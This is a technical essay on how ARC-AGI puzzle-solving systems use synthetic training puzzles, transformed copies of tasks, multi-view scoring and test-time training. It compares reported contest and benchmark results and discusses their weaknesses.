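The first 2,000 rules all select an object, transform its shape and draw the result. For example, one rule selects the object with the smallest extent along a diagonal, shifts it up by one cell, and draws the original above the shifted copy. The other 10,000 rules come from seven families, which include comparing two panels, repairing a flaw in a symmetrical pattern, counting features of objects, and casting rays from coloured sources. Column-fill would be closest to the rules about rays.

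Two programs can look different but apply the same rule, such as "fill the column below the cell" and "draw a line from the cell to the bottom edge". To detect such duplicates, the researchers ran each candidate on a fixed set of test grids and recorded the outputs. They kept a candidate only if its outputs differed in at least three places from those of every rule already admitted, even after allowing for rotations and reflections. Of the 89,600 candidates for the later 10,000 rules, 37,102 passed. About two thirds of the rejected candidates duplicated another rule.

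The researchers then checked each task, which has five demonstration pairs and one test pair. Up to eight similar rules, and every rule whose program differs from the correct one in a single element, each had to give a wrong answer on at least two of the six pairs. Column-fill would pass this check against its most obvious alternative, "fill the whole column", which fails on three of column-fill's four pairs. Twelve simple solvers that rely on shortcuts, such as returning the input unchanged, cropping it or swapping two colours, also had to fail.

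The final corpus has 95,993 tasks, up to eight for each of the 12,000 rules. The checks show that a task excludes its nearest competitors in the corpus, but the researchers did not test whether a person could work out the rule.

### What practice may teach

Li and colleagues trained on whole tasks. For each task, the model receives the demonstration pairs and the test input, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

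−log *p*(correct test output | demonstration pairs, test input).

This number falls as the model gives the correct grid a higher probability. A model that writes programs trains the same way, with the correct program in place of the correct grid.

Training of this kind could teach a model the basic format, such as keeping rows the same length, choosing the output's size and copying unchanged cells correctly. NVARC's model did not have to learn all of this, because the team cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, mainly the ten colours and a few markers. Training could also teach a model a range of transformations, such as extending lines, completing patterns and sorting objects by size.

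The third is the habit of inferring a rule from the demonstration pairs. Suppose one training task is column-fill and another has cells that fill upward. Both could have the same test input but require different outputs, so the model can only get both right by using the demonstrations. With enough different rules, the easiest way to reduce the error might be to learn a general method for inferring the rule from the pairs.

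This habit would be the most valuable of the three but is the hardest to demonstrate. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* trained NVARC's model on 36,000 tasks from 72 programs, plus 1,090 real tasks. The library clearly grew, as the model's score on new tasks from the same 72 programs rose from 14 to 148 out of 240. But its score on real evaluation tasks went from 9 to 8 out of 47 test inputs. With only 72 programs, learning each one may have been easier than learning a general method.

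### Scores as the data grew

The BARC experiments show most clearly what more synthetic data can add. Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, and tested them on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts each. Some versions wrote the answer grid directly, while others wrote many programs and kept those that reproduced the demonstration pairs. The figures below exclude test-time training.

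| Synthetic training set | Direct answers | Programs | Programs sampled per task | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 problems, GPT-4o-mini descriptions | 13.5% | 11.1% | 2,048 | 19.5% |
| 100,000 problems, GPT-4 descriptions | 15.3% | 18.8% | 2,048 | 26.5% |
| ARC-Heavy, 200,000 problems | 19.3% | 30.5% | 10,000 | 37.5% |
| ARC-Potpourri, 400,000 problems | 29.1% | 38.0% | 20,000 | – |

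The column for programs overstates the effect of the data, because the larger training sets were also paired with more sampling at test time. Direct answers are a better guide, and their accuracy nearly doubled between the second row and the last, while the number of problems quadrupled. But the mix of problems also changed, and the largest gain came with ARC-Potpourri, the first set to include examples from re-ARC. Part of that gain may have come from practising the 400 human-designed rules of the official training tasks.

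The combined system reached 56.75% with test-time training and a better way of choosing between candidate answers. It needed too much computation to run in the contest. A reduced version scored 36.5% on the public evaluation tasks but only 19% on the harder private ones.

The quality of the puzzles also mattered. The first two rows have the same number of problems, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code for both. Having GPT-4 write the descriptions raised the combined score by seven points, mostly by improving the models that wrote programs.

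Writing more seeds by hand soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues suggest that each seed introduces a few core concepts, and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. They use this to answer the objection that training on 400,000 problems is cheating on a test of learning from few examples. They see the 160 seeds as the real training data and the rest as computation done in advance. They argue that this makes the method efficient in its use of examples, though not of computing power.

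This undercounts the inputs. GPT-4 contributed what it had learned in training, which may have included information about ARC. The 100,000 re-ARC examples in the largest set also depend on programs that Hodel wrote by hand for all 400 training tasks, not just the 160 that have seeds.

Zhao and colleagues found even larger gains from new instances of known rules. They trained a small network from scratch, with and without generated examples. Adding examples from re-ARC raised accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks from 62.7% to 80.7%, and adding examples from Re-ARC2 raised it on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks from 18.6% to 37.2%. The generators cover only training tasks, so the network improved on tasks for which it had no generated examples. Both versions of the network did train on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, but not on their test answers.

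This result is much better than that of Nishat and colleagues' tiny language models, which also practised on generated puzzles. It suggests that practising on new instances can help with new rules, if the practised rules are varied enough and similar in style to those in the test. In a single run on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the older re-ARC examples raised the score to only 28.5%, so the extra rules in Re-ARC2 probably helped. Increasing the number of transformed copies of the Re-ARC2 examples from 10 to 100 added only about one point.

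It is hard to say how much the synthetic puzzles contributed to NVARC's score. Chollet and colleagues describe its entry as a version of the system that won the 2024 contest, with heavy use of synthetic data. The 2024 winners, The ARChitects, also updated that system and reached 16.94% on the live ranking in August 2025. NVARC reported 27.64% on hidden tasks that year. A difference of almost 11 points is what one would expect if the extra puzzles helped a lot, but the teams also used different base models and settings, which may explain some of it.

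### Real tasks against synthetic ones

The ARChitects trained a language model to write programs that draw screens like those of old video games, then tried to turn the screens into puzzles. Only about one in 50 to 100 of the results seemed novel and interesting enough to keep. The team selected 150 tasks but gave up the idea after early tests showed too little improvement. That set was tiny compared with NVARC's 103,000 puzzles, so the result mostly shows how hard it is to generate good puzzles. The team still trained its final model on the generated sets re-ARC, ARC-Heavy and ARC-GEN-100K.

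*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a much more thorough failure. The researchers continued training NVARC's released model on different mixtures of real and synthetic tasks. They scored the resulting models on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, under the contest's limits and with NVARC's usual training on each test task.

The real data consisted of 1,920 records, 800 from ARC-AGI-1 and 1,120 from ARC-AGI-2, which covered every public task and its answers. Many tasks appear in both collections, so the records contain only 1,147 different tasks. The synthetic data came from the new corpus, the generator with 72 programs, and an older generator called FORGE50.

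| Further training of NVARC's model | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96 |
| 1,920 real records | 22 | 31.72 |
| Real records, then a mix with 25% FORGE50 puzzles | 1 | 29.31 |
| 86% FORGE50 puzzles, 12% real, 2% hand-made | 1 | 28.47 |
| 1,920 real records and 95,993 corpus tasks | 1 | 28.61 |
| 1,920 real records and 5,580 synthetic tasks | 1 | 28.06 |
| 36,000 tasks from 72 programs, with 1,090 real tasks | 2 | 26.88 |

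Continued training on real tasks added almost three points. No model trained on the new synthetic tasks did better than the model trained only on real ones.

Scores from repeated runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so two single runs need to differ by about 5.4 points before the difference is convincing. No single synthetic result, taken alone, is clearly worse than 31.72.

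The six synthetic runs are more persuasive together. They average 28.0, 3.7 points below the model trained on real tasks. With the same run-to-run variation, an average of six runs would typically be off by about 0.8 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The average is also about one point below the original model, but that difference could be chance. The synthetic tasks seem to have cancelled the benefit of the real ones, but there is no good evidence that they left the model worse than before training.

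The comparison has other weaknesses. The models differed in how long they trained, which weights they started from and sometimes which software version they ran in. Real tasks made up only about 2% of the mixture with the whole corpus, so the low score might reflect too little practice on real tasks as much as any harm from the synthetic ones.

A closer comparison used identical code. The best system ran the real-task model on all four graphics processors, with better scheduling, and averaged 33.06 over five runs. When the model trained further on FORGE50 puzzles replaced it on one of the four processors, the average was 32.64 over three runs. That difference is well within the noise, so the substitution neither helped nor clearly hurt.

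### Why the new puzzles may have failed

The corpus was built with unusual care about duplicates and ambiguous puzzles, but its tasks look quite unlike real ones. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* compares the two in detail.

| | New corpus | ARC-AGI-2 training | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cells per input | 750 | 100 | 361 |
| Average colours per input | 6.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
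| Inputs with black as the commonest colour | 10.0% | 66.8% | 34.5% |
| Pairs whose output has the input's shape | 10.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Pairs whose output is smaller | 83.5% | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Pairs whose output is larger | 0.0% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Tasks whose outputs all have one shape | 0.2% | 41.3% | 20.0% |

Most real tasks change something inside a grid without changing its size, whereas most tasks in the corpus pick something out of a large, colourful grid and draw it in a smaller one. Column-fill would be very unusual in the corpus because its grids are so small and have so few colours. It would also fail the check for the 10,000 later rules, which requires outputs of at least two different shapes.

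The corpus also uses colours differently from real tasks. Each input in the corpus has a strip of ten cells along one edge showing what six of the colours stand for, such as object or background, and every pair uses a new set of colours. A model that learns to read this strip can rely on it in every task in the corpus. Most real tasks have no key, and where there is one, it can take any form. Many real tasks also keep a colour's meaning constant throughout, which the corpus never does.

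Some of these differences came directly from the quality checks. To remove easy shortcuts, the researchers rejected any task that cropping could solve, which also removed a common type of real puzzle. In the ARC-AGI-2 training set, 23.7% of outputs smaller than their inputs are a piece cut out of the input, compared with 0.1% in the corpus.

The corpus may also have been too hard. NVARC's model solved 2 of 30 corpus-style and related synthetic tasks that it had not trained on, and 6 after training on each task's demonstrations. The median task in the corpus is almost twice as long in tokens as a public evaluation task, which leaves the model less room to practise and check its answers.

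The researchers suggest that the mismatch may have limited what the model could transfer to real tasks, but they did not test this. Large grids can't be the only problem, because training on the 36,000 tasks from 72 programs produced the lowest scores of all, even though those tasks included every input size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 in nearly equal numbers. However, that set had too few rules to show whether a more varied set would work.

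Another possibility is that NVARC's model had already learned most of what synthetic puzzles could teach it. It had trained on more than 100,000 of them before the experiment began, and real tasks were scarcer. The real records also included the public evaluation tasks, which closely match the hidden ones in difficulty. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues saw such large gains with a network that started untrained and practised rules taken from real tasks. Every model in the comparison had already had a great deal of synthetic training, so the failure is limited evidence about whether such training is necessary.

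## Transformed copies and agreement between views

Developers can make more training tasks by applying the same rotation, reflection or recolouring to every grid in an existing task, or by reordering its demonstration pairs. These copies offer less variety than tasks with new rules, but they take only a few lines of code to make, and their answers are always known. A system can also use these changes when answering, by attempting one puzzle in several forms and comparing the results.

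### Counting the copies

A square has eight symmetries: leaving it alone, three rotations (a quarter, half or three-quarter turn) and four reflections (across the horizontal, the vertical and the two diagonals). They also work on rectangular grids, although some of them swap height and width. Ten colours allow 10! = 3,628,800 relabellings, so each task has

8 × 10! = 29,030,400

versions before any reordering. The three demonstration pairs of the column-fill task can appear in six orders, which brings its total to 174,182,400. Many of these look the same, because swapping two colours that never appear changes nothing. Column-fill uses five colours, counting black, so it has 8 × 30,240 = 241,920 visibly different versions for each order of the pairs.

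One of the transformed copies, shown below, results from a quarter turn anticlockwise and a recolouring that swaps 3 with 5, 6 with 1, 2 with 7, and 8 with 4.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test

Input     0 0 0 0    1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 4 0 0
          0 5 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 7 0    0 0 0 0

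Output    0 0 0 0    1 1 1 1    0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0       ?
          0 5 5 5    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 7 7
```

The transformed task is valid, but its rule is now that the coloured cell fills the row to its right. The correct test output has 4s in the last three cells of the second row. Turning that grid clockwise and swapping the colours back gives the answer to the original task.

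The ARChitects (Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann) saw the same difficulty with vertical patterns that GPT-4 had shown. Their model gave a low probability to some correct answers with important vertical lines, and did much better when they turned the task on its side.

### What the programmer assumes

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) states the assumption behind these copies formally. Let *p* be a task, *s* a possible answer and *φ* a transformation. Then *φ* is valid if

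*P*(*s* | *p*) = *P*(*φ*(*s*) | *φ*(*p*))

for every task and answer. In words, an answer is exactly as likely to be right for the original task as the transformed answer is for the transformed task.

No single puzzle shows that transformed versions of its rule are just as likely in other puzzles. The three column-fill pairs, for example, show that cells fill downward, but not that "fill to the right" would have been equally likely. The programmer knows this about ARC as a whole and builds it in by treating all the copies as equally good. Chollet's list of presupposed knowledge includes rotation and symmetry, but recognising a rotated shape is different from expecting rotated rules, and the list does not mention interchangeable colours. By Chollet's definition, then, the transformations are built-in knowledge, and a fair measure of learning efficiency would have to count them.

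The assumption can also be false. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a solver built from several commercial models, some of which write programs. Land considered using rotated and recoloured pairs as extra tests for these programs but dropped the idea, partly because rotating a task changes its meaning if "down" matters, as in tasks about gravity.

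The objection is right for that use, because a program that correctly fills columns downward would fail on a rotated pair, and the solver would reject it. The problem mostly disappears if the system rotates every grid in the task, including the test input, because all the cells then fill in the same new direction.

Transforming a puzzle still does some harm when the demonstrations leave the rule open. In one of Land's examples, something like water flows downward in the demonstrations, and the second test input adds walls that no demonstration contains. People can probably guess what should happen from what they know about water. If the grids were turned sideways and recoloured, people might not think of water, and the intended answer would be less obvious.

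Black is the riskiest colour to change because it is often the background. The ARChitects' first report mentions giving the background colour special treatment, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* kept black fixed in one set of training data. Keeping black fixed leaves 8 × 9! = 2,903,040 versions.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which treats the puzzles as images, also shifts and enlarges the grids, on the assumption that neither change affects the task. This produces more copies, but it can also break a task's rule. For example, "move the block three cells" would no longer hold if the grids in a task were enlarged by different amounts.

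### Searching for candidate answers

The ARChitects used transformed copies of tasks at every stage of the system they entered in the 2024 contest, which scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In *The LLM ARChitect*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann report training their best model on 531,318 examples with no exact repeats, although each of the 400 public evaluation tasks appeared 128 times in different versions. The model has eight billion weights and writes the answer grid directly, one token per cell. During the contest, the system first trained the model further on the test tasks, then produced 8 to 16 transformed versions, or views, of each task.

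A model writing a grid assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual method, greedy decoding, picks the most likely token each time. This gives only one answer per view and can't recover from an early mistake. Sampling tokens at random gives more varied answers, but it wastes time on repeated answers and may still miss a good one.

The ARChitects used a depth-first search instead. The program follows one sequence of tokens, multiplying their probabilities as it goes, and abandons the sequence when the product falls below a cut-off *T*. It then backs up to the last choice and tries the next option.

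Suppose in the column-fill test the model is almost certain of every cell except the one below the 8, where it assigns 70% to another 8 and 30% to black. With a cut-off of 9%, the search follows both branches. If the black branch later splits evenly four ways, each continuation has a probability of 7.5%, and the search drops them all.

This finds every answer above the cut-off. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to at most 100%, a 9% cut-off allows no more than eleven answers per view. The system then reverses each view's rotation and recolouring and merges identical candidates.

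### Scoring each candidate in every view

The likeliest answer in one view is often wrong, so the same model also judges the candidates. The system transforms each candidate *s* into every view *j* and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives it:

score(*s*) = Σⱼ log *P̂*(*φⱼ*(*s*) | *φⱼ*(*p*)).

Here *P̂* is the model's estimate of the probability. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. Statisticians call this a product of experts, and here the experts are one model applied to different views. The two candidates with the highest scores become the system's two attempts.

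In the following made-up case, candidate A is the correct column-fill answer and candidate B wrongly fills the whole column.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Product | Sum of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.030 | −3.49 |
| B (whole column) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.005 | −5.34 |

B has a much higher probability than A in view 1 and a slightly higher average, but A has the higher product because the model gives B a very low probability in view 3. That probability is below the cut-off, so the search would never have produced B from view 3. It is found only because every candidate is scored in every view.

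Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for multiplying. Let *P* be the true distribution over answers, *P̂ⱼ* the model's distribution in view *j*, and *P̄* the geometric mean of the *m* views, rescaled by a constant *Z* so that its probabilities sum to one. Then

KL(*P* ‖ *P̄*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ KL(*P* ‖ *P̂ⱼ*) + log *Z*, with log *Z* ≤ 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an estimate is from the truth. By this measure, the combined estimate is at least as close to the truth as the individual views are on average, and it gains more when they disagree. But it may still be worse than the best single view, and it may not rank the right answer first. The result also assumes that the transformations are valid.

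### How much each part adds

The 2025 paper added the parts one at a time and tested two models on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| System, each row adding one part | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| One candidate from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Scoring the candidates in 16 more views | 59.5% | 67.6% |
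| Depth-first search, 9% cut-off | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, using several views and searching them added 27 points, about as much as test-time training. The transformations do not account for all 18 points in the third row. The system in that row chose its two answers from sixteen candidates, while the one above it had only two, and extra samples from the original view might also have helped. The gains also depend on the order in which the team added the parts.

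These results count against the claim that models need huge numbers of invented puzzles, because at least on ARC-AGI-1, a system did well without training on invented rules. The team trained only on re-ARC, which contains generated examples of the 400 official training rules, because collections with new rules might include some that resemble those in the test. Even after 1,200 passes over the official rules, the larger model scored only 18.3% before the later steps, but it finished well above the 56.75% that BARC reached on the same tasks after training on 400,000 problems.

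Applying different methods of combining views to the same candidates tests the methods more cleanly. With the larger model and a 9% cut-off, the correct answer was among the candidates for 76.0% of tasks. Ranking candidates by their highest probability in any view solved 63.5% of tasks, by their average probability 66.6%, by their lowest 68.8%, and by the product of their probabilities across views 71.6%. The lowest probability was a better guide than the average, which is expected if wrong answers tend to receive a low probability in at least one view.

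The benefit varies between models. In the team's 2024 tests, scoring in eight views raised one model's result from 60.5% to 72.5% on 100 held-out tasks. A smaller model, trained only on re-ARC, rose from 51.0% to 54.5% on all 400 tasks.

The search itself mainly saves time. All the systems below used the larger model and 16 views, and the times are for searching all 400 tasks on one consumer graphics card.

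| Search method | Correct answer among candidates | Candidates per task | Search time | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9 h 39 min | 67.6% |
| Four random samples per view | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39 h 47 min | 70.8% |
| Depth-first, 20% cut-off | 73.5% | 4.9 | 5 h 58 min | 70.0% |
| Depth-first, 9% cut-off | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9 h 32 min | 71.6% |
| Depth-first, 0.5% cut-off | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80 h 56 min | 71.8% |

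Lowering the cut-off from 9% to 0.5% let the search find the correct answer for 30 more tasks, but the final score rose by only about one task because the system usually failed to pick the additional correct answers from the much larger set of candidates. By contrast, a version trained on Sudoku solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles and chose the correct solution every time the search had found it. A wrong Sudoku solution breaks known rules, whereas a wrong ARC answer may follow a rule that fits all the demonstrations.

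### Voting, and when agreement misleads

A simpler method is to let each view produce an answer and choose the most frequent one. Cole and Osman argue that this works because each puzzle has only one correct grid, so correct answers always match, while wrong answers are spread across many different grids. On the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, without test-time training, the scores of three MindsAI models rose from 0 to 5, 5 to 13 and 10 to 18 with voting. The voting systems also used a more thorough search, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

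Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how much voting helped a network with only seven million weights. The network solved 29.25% of the public evaluation tasks from the original view and 40.00% by voting over 1,000 transformed views, with the same weights. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), 1,000 transformed copies per puzzle was still the usual number for training such networks.

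NVARC's system combines voting with scoring. It searches 16 views with a 20% cut-off and counts how often each candidate turns up. A candidate's score is that count minus its average negative log-probability in eight new views. A candidate that turns up ten times with an average of 0.5 scores 9.5, while one that turns up three times with an average of 0.1 scores 2.9. The count usually determines the ranking, and the probabilities separate candidates with similar counts.

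None of these methods can correct a mistake that the model makes in every view. In the water task, most of Land's 29 candidates agreed on a wrong answer that ignored the walls. Those candidates came from different models and formats, so they should have been more independent than one model's answers to rotated copies.

The model also has to be competent in the views it uses. Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, trained a small model on grids written row by row, then combined its scores for row-by-row and column-by-column versions. Reported accuracy on the public evaluation tasks fell from 21.7% to zero. The team plausibly blames the unfamiliar column format, but the figures are suspect because accuracy exactly equals the share of outputs that were valid grids in every test of their model, which would mean that every valid grid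 was correct.

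## Training the model again on each puzzle

The ARChitects' other large gain came from test-time training, which means briefly training the model on a puzzle's demonstration pairs before it answers that puzzle. Unlike searching and scoring many views of the puzzle, this changes the model's weights.

The puzzle's example pairs are already in the prompt, so training on them gives the model no new information. The training does not use the hidden test outputs, and the contest allows this method.

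### One puzzle, 384 practice tasks

For the column-fill task, a typical version works like this:

1. The system hides one demonstration pair, say pair 3, and treats its input as the test input. Pairs 1 and 2 remain as demonstrations. This makes a complete practice task with a known answer. Hiding pair 1 or pair 2 instead gives two more. Researchers call this leave-one-out.
2. It makes transformed copies of each practice task. With all eight symmetries and 16 recolourings, column-fill yields 3 × 8 × 16 = 384 examples.
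3. It trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, to predict the hidden outputs.
4. The model, with the adapter attached, receives all three original pairs and the real test input, and writes its answer.
5. The system discards the adapter, which restores the original model, and moves on to the next puzzle.

Step 3 reduces the same quantity as ordinary training on puzzles, with the hidden output in place of the test output.

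LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *BA*.

Here *s* is a constant, and training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 128, *B* is 4,096 by 128 and *A* is 128 by 4,096, so together they have about one million. Training the adapter therefore takes much less memory than training the whole model, and the system can load the main model once and swap adapters between puzzles.

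Leave-one-out is weaker when a task has only two pairs, because each practice task then has a single demonstration. If that demonstration were the ambiguous pair 2 of column-fill, the model could not work out the rule from it, even though the hidden output would show which rule was right.

### The first systematic tests

The MindsAI team, which led the ARC contest at the end of 2023, was early to use test-time training in it. The most detailed early study, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), examined which parts of the method mattered. It traces the general idea to 1992 work on "local learning", in which a system adjusts itself to each new case.

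They first trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights on synthetic puzzles. At test time, the system generated up to 250 examples for each task and trained a separate rank-128 adapter on them in two passes.

Most of the experiments used the smallest model and 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. The table shows how many tasks the model solved with two attempts. The paper gives some of these numbers as percentages, but they match its other figures only if read as counts.

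| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Training on the hidden output only | 26 |
| Less precise weights, to save memory | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Single pairs, with no demonstrations beside them | 18 |
| No transformed copies | 13 |

The transformed copies mattered most. Some went beyond rotation and recolouring and changed the rule. One transformation attaches an upside-down copy of every grid below the original. In the column-fill puzzle, this puts two coloured cells in the same column, and the rule becomes "fill the gap between them". The model therefore trained on similar rules as well as the original one.

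The format of the examples mattered too. In the version with single pairs, the model learned to turn each input into its output without seeing any other pair. This takes less computation, but the model solved 11 fewer tasks than with the full method. The full method trains the model to use demonstrations, as it must when it answers.

In the full method, the model also learned to predict the outputs of the remaining demonstrations, each from the pairs before it. Without this training, it solved three fewer tasks. With only 80 tasks and no thorough analysis of errors, a difference of three could easily be chance, but the losses of 11 and 16 tasks are much more convincing.

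The largest model's score on all 400 public evaluation tasks rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The full system also voted over transformed views, which may account for part of the gain. But the ARChitects gained 26 points from retraining before adding any extra views, which suggests that retraining alone can produce a gain of about this size.

Akyürek and colleagues also combined their method with BARC, the system that trained on puzzles written by a language model. Retraining BARC's direct-answer model gave a score of 53.0%, and adding BARC's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the human average with two attempts. Talley and colleagues report that the method scored 47.5% on the harder semi-private tasks. It took about 12 hours to process 100 tasks on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, which was too slow for the hardware of the 2024 contest.

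### What the earlier practice contributes

All the main ARC results in the study come from models that had already trained on puzzles. Without such training, Llama 3 did extremely poorly on the public evaluation tasks. Akyürek and colleagues write that the starting model's abilities significantly influence the final score. The increase from 5 solved tasks to 29 therefore measures what retraining adds to earlier puzzle training, and is not evidence that retraining could replace it.

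The kind of practice a model has had before retraining affects its score. With the same retraining procedure, the team's own eight-billion-weight model scored 47.1% and BARC's model scored 53.0%. BARC's model had practised on a different and probably much more varied collection of puzzles.

The team also varied the practice data. It had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write 6,426 puzzle generators, in addition to the existing re-ARC generators. Models trained on different mixtures scored about the same before test-time training but differed considerably after it. The best mixture left out the puzzles written by language models. The researchers suspect that many of these were poor and needed better filtering. They give examples, including some in which they could not find a simple rule.

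A model's score before retraining is therefore a poor guide to how well it will adapt. Model size was not a reliable guide either. The three-billion-weight model scored higher than the one-billion-weight model before retraining, but the two scored the same afterwards.

Outside ARC, the study did find gains without earlier practice on similar tasks. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult text problems, such as closing nested brackets in the right order. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy was 50.5%, and retraining it on those examples raised this to 57.8%. On a few kinds of problem, the gain was between 20 and 50 percentage points. However, the model had been reading text throughout pretraining, whereas it had almost no preparation for grids.

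Retraining can also fail. When Talley and colleagues retrained their small, 20-million-weight model, its accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks fell to zero, as it had when they combined views. It produced no valid grids on those tasks, and even on the training tasks 98.1% of its outputs were invalid. The researchers blame overfitting, which means learning the details of the demonstrations instead of the rule, but an overfitted model should still produce grids. It seems that either the update destroyed the model's ability to write a grid or the code had a fault.

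### The winning system of 2025

NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%, while the fourth-place team scored 6.67%. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in both 2024 and 2025.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes how NVARC's released four-billion-weight model handles each task. The system attaches a fresh adapter of rank 256, twice the rank Akyürek and colleagues used, and trains it in one pass over 128 transformed copies of the demonstrations. The copies are made from eight symmetries and 16 recolourings, with the pairs in shuffled order. The system then runs the search and scoring over transformed views.

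Each copy contains all of a task's pairs, so the system does not have to build a separate version for each hidden pair. If the model learns to predict every output in a copy, as it does in the study's training before the contest, it trains on 384 outputs from 128 copies of column-fill. The leave-one-out version has the same number, but here the first output in each copy has no demonstration before it.

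Retraining takes between 193 and 870 seconds per task on one of the contest's four processors, and the whole procedure takes between 517 and 1,371 seconds. To finish 240 tasks in twelve hours, each processor can spend an average of 720 seconds on each task it handles. The slowest tasks take almost twice that, so the system must finish others in less than the average time.

Two changes to the settings were each followed by a lower score. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a fifth of its usual value, the system scored 25.69, compared with an average of 28.96 for the unchanged released model. When they trained on 160 copies twice over and slightly loosened the search, the score fell to 20.00. Each change was run only once, but repeated runs of the same system typically differ by only about two points, so the second drop is probably real. The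 longer training may have overfitted the demonstrations, or it may have used up time that the search needed.

It is uncertain how much of NVARC's score comes from retraining. In the study's run with fixed weights, the model scored only 10.42, more than 18 points below its score with retraining. But that run also left out the search and used a different language model to choose between the candidates, so the difference is the combined effect of these changes.

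### A model one twentieth the size

*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) describes another 2025 entry, which allows a cleaner comparison. The model has only 200 million weights and is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole puzzle and another writes the answer. It scored 27.08% on Kaggle's live ranking, almost the same as the 27.64% that NVARC reported on hidden tasks.

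The team generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like tasks and trained the small model on them using 64 Nvidia H100 processors. At test time, the team built roughly 20 to 60 examples from each puzzle by leave-one-out, which holds out one of the puzzle's demonstrations at a time, and trained a rank-8 adapter on those examples.

| | Akyürek and colleagues | NVARC, released model | Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues |
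|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 8 billion | 4 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Adapter rank | 128 | 256 | 8 |
| Examples per task | Up to 250 | 128 | About 20 to 60 |
| Test tasks | 400 public, ARC-AGI-1 | 120 semi-private, ARC-AGI-2 | 177 made by the team |
| Score without retraining | 18.3% | No clean comparison | 13.56% |
| Score with retraining | 47.1% | 28.96% | 46.08% |

To measure the effect of each part of the system, the team designed 177 new tasks by hand and ran each version of the system on them five times. Removing test-time training lowered the average score from 46.08% to 13.56%. The standard deviation between runs was less than half a point, too small to account for the drop. Test-time training roughly doubled the running time.

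In this experiment, retraining raised the share of tasks for which the correct grid was among the system's candidates from 30% to 69%. When the correct grid was among them, the system picked it about two thirds of the time, up from a little under half. If only the candidates had improved, the score would have risen to about 31%. The rest of the gain came from better choices, probably because the retrained model also scores the candidates.

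The team had used the 177 tasks throughout development, so they were not a fully independent test. The tasks also came from the team itself and may suit the system's training better than the hidden tasks do. Both scores could therefore be too high, but this is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 32 points between them.

### Learning a rule or finding one

Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as a search for a program, in which the weights come to represent a solver for one task. For a column-fill puzzle with a colour key, the adapter would encode something like the rule "red cells fill upward and blue cells fill downward", which may not have appeared in the model's earlier training.

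The model may instead have learned the rule before the test, in which case the demonstrations only help it select that rule. Its millions of practice puzzles probably included cells filling columns in every direction, and a few small updates might just make the right transformation more likely than the others.

The need for earlier practice and the success of such small adapters both fit the second reading, but neither proves it. A person also needs some experience with grids before a new puzzle makes sense, and a small change to a large network can greatly change its output.

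The simplest version of the second reading is that retraining only helps the model choose among a few rules to which it already gave high probability. If so, the right answer should often have been among the model's candidates before retraining. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues generate around 180 candidates per task, and retraining raised the share of tasks with the correct grid among them by about 39 percentage points. If the model had already learned something about the rules for these additional tasks, the prompt alone was not enough for it to use that knowledge.

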